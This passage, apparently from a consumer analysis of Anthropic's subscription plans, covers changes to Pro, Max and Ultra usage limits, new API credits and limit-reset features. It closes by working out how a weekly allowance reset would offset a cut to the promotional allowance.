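Verified Ultra subscribers do have more control, because they can use their weekly allowance whenever it suits them, which is useful before a deadline. Pro and Max subscribers still have the five-hour limit. The change also fits the "feel" part of the promise well, because Ultra subscribers face fewer interruptions while their weekly total stays the same.

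The visibility of usage limits improved less. Pro subscribers considering an upgrade can now see how much larger their weekly allowance would be, which required three different emails in 2025. But Anthropic still doesn't say how many tokens Pro includes.

The November help page also lists two features that could matter more to heavy users. Max, Ultra and Team subscribers get monthly API credits, which they can use to run their own software. Some subscribers also have a "limit reset", which refills either the five-hour or the weekly allowance. The page gives no starting date for either feature, so they may predate the August promise.

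If the old standard weekly allowance is 100 units, the cut took 25 units a week from someone who used the whole promotional allowance, or 125 units over five weeks. Resetting an empty weekly allowance restores 125 units. One reset every five weeks would make up for the entire cut, but only for a subscriber who could save it until the allowance had run out.
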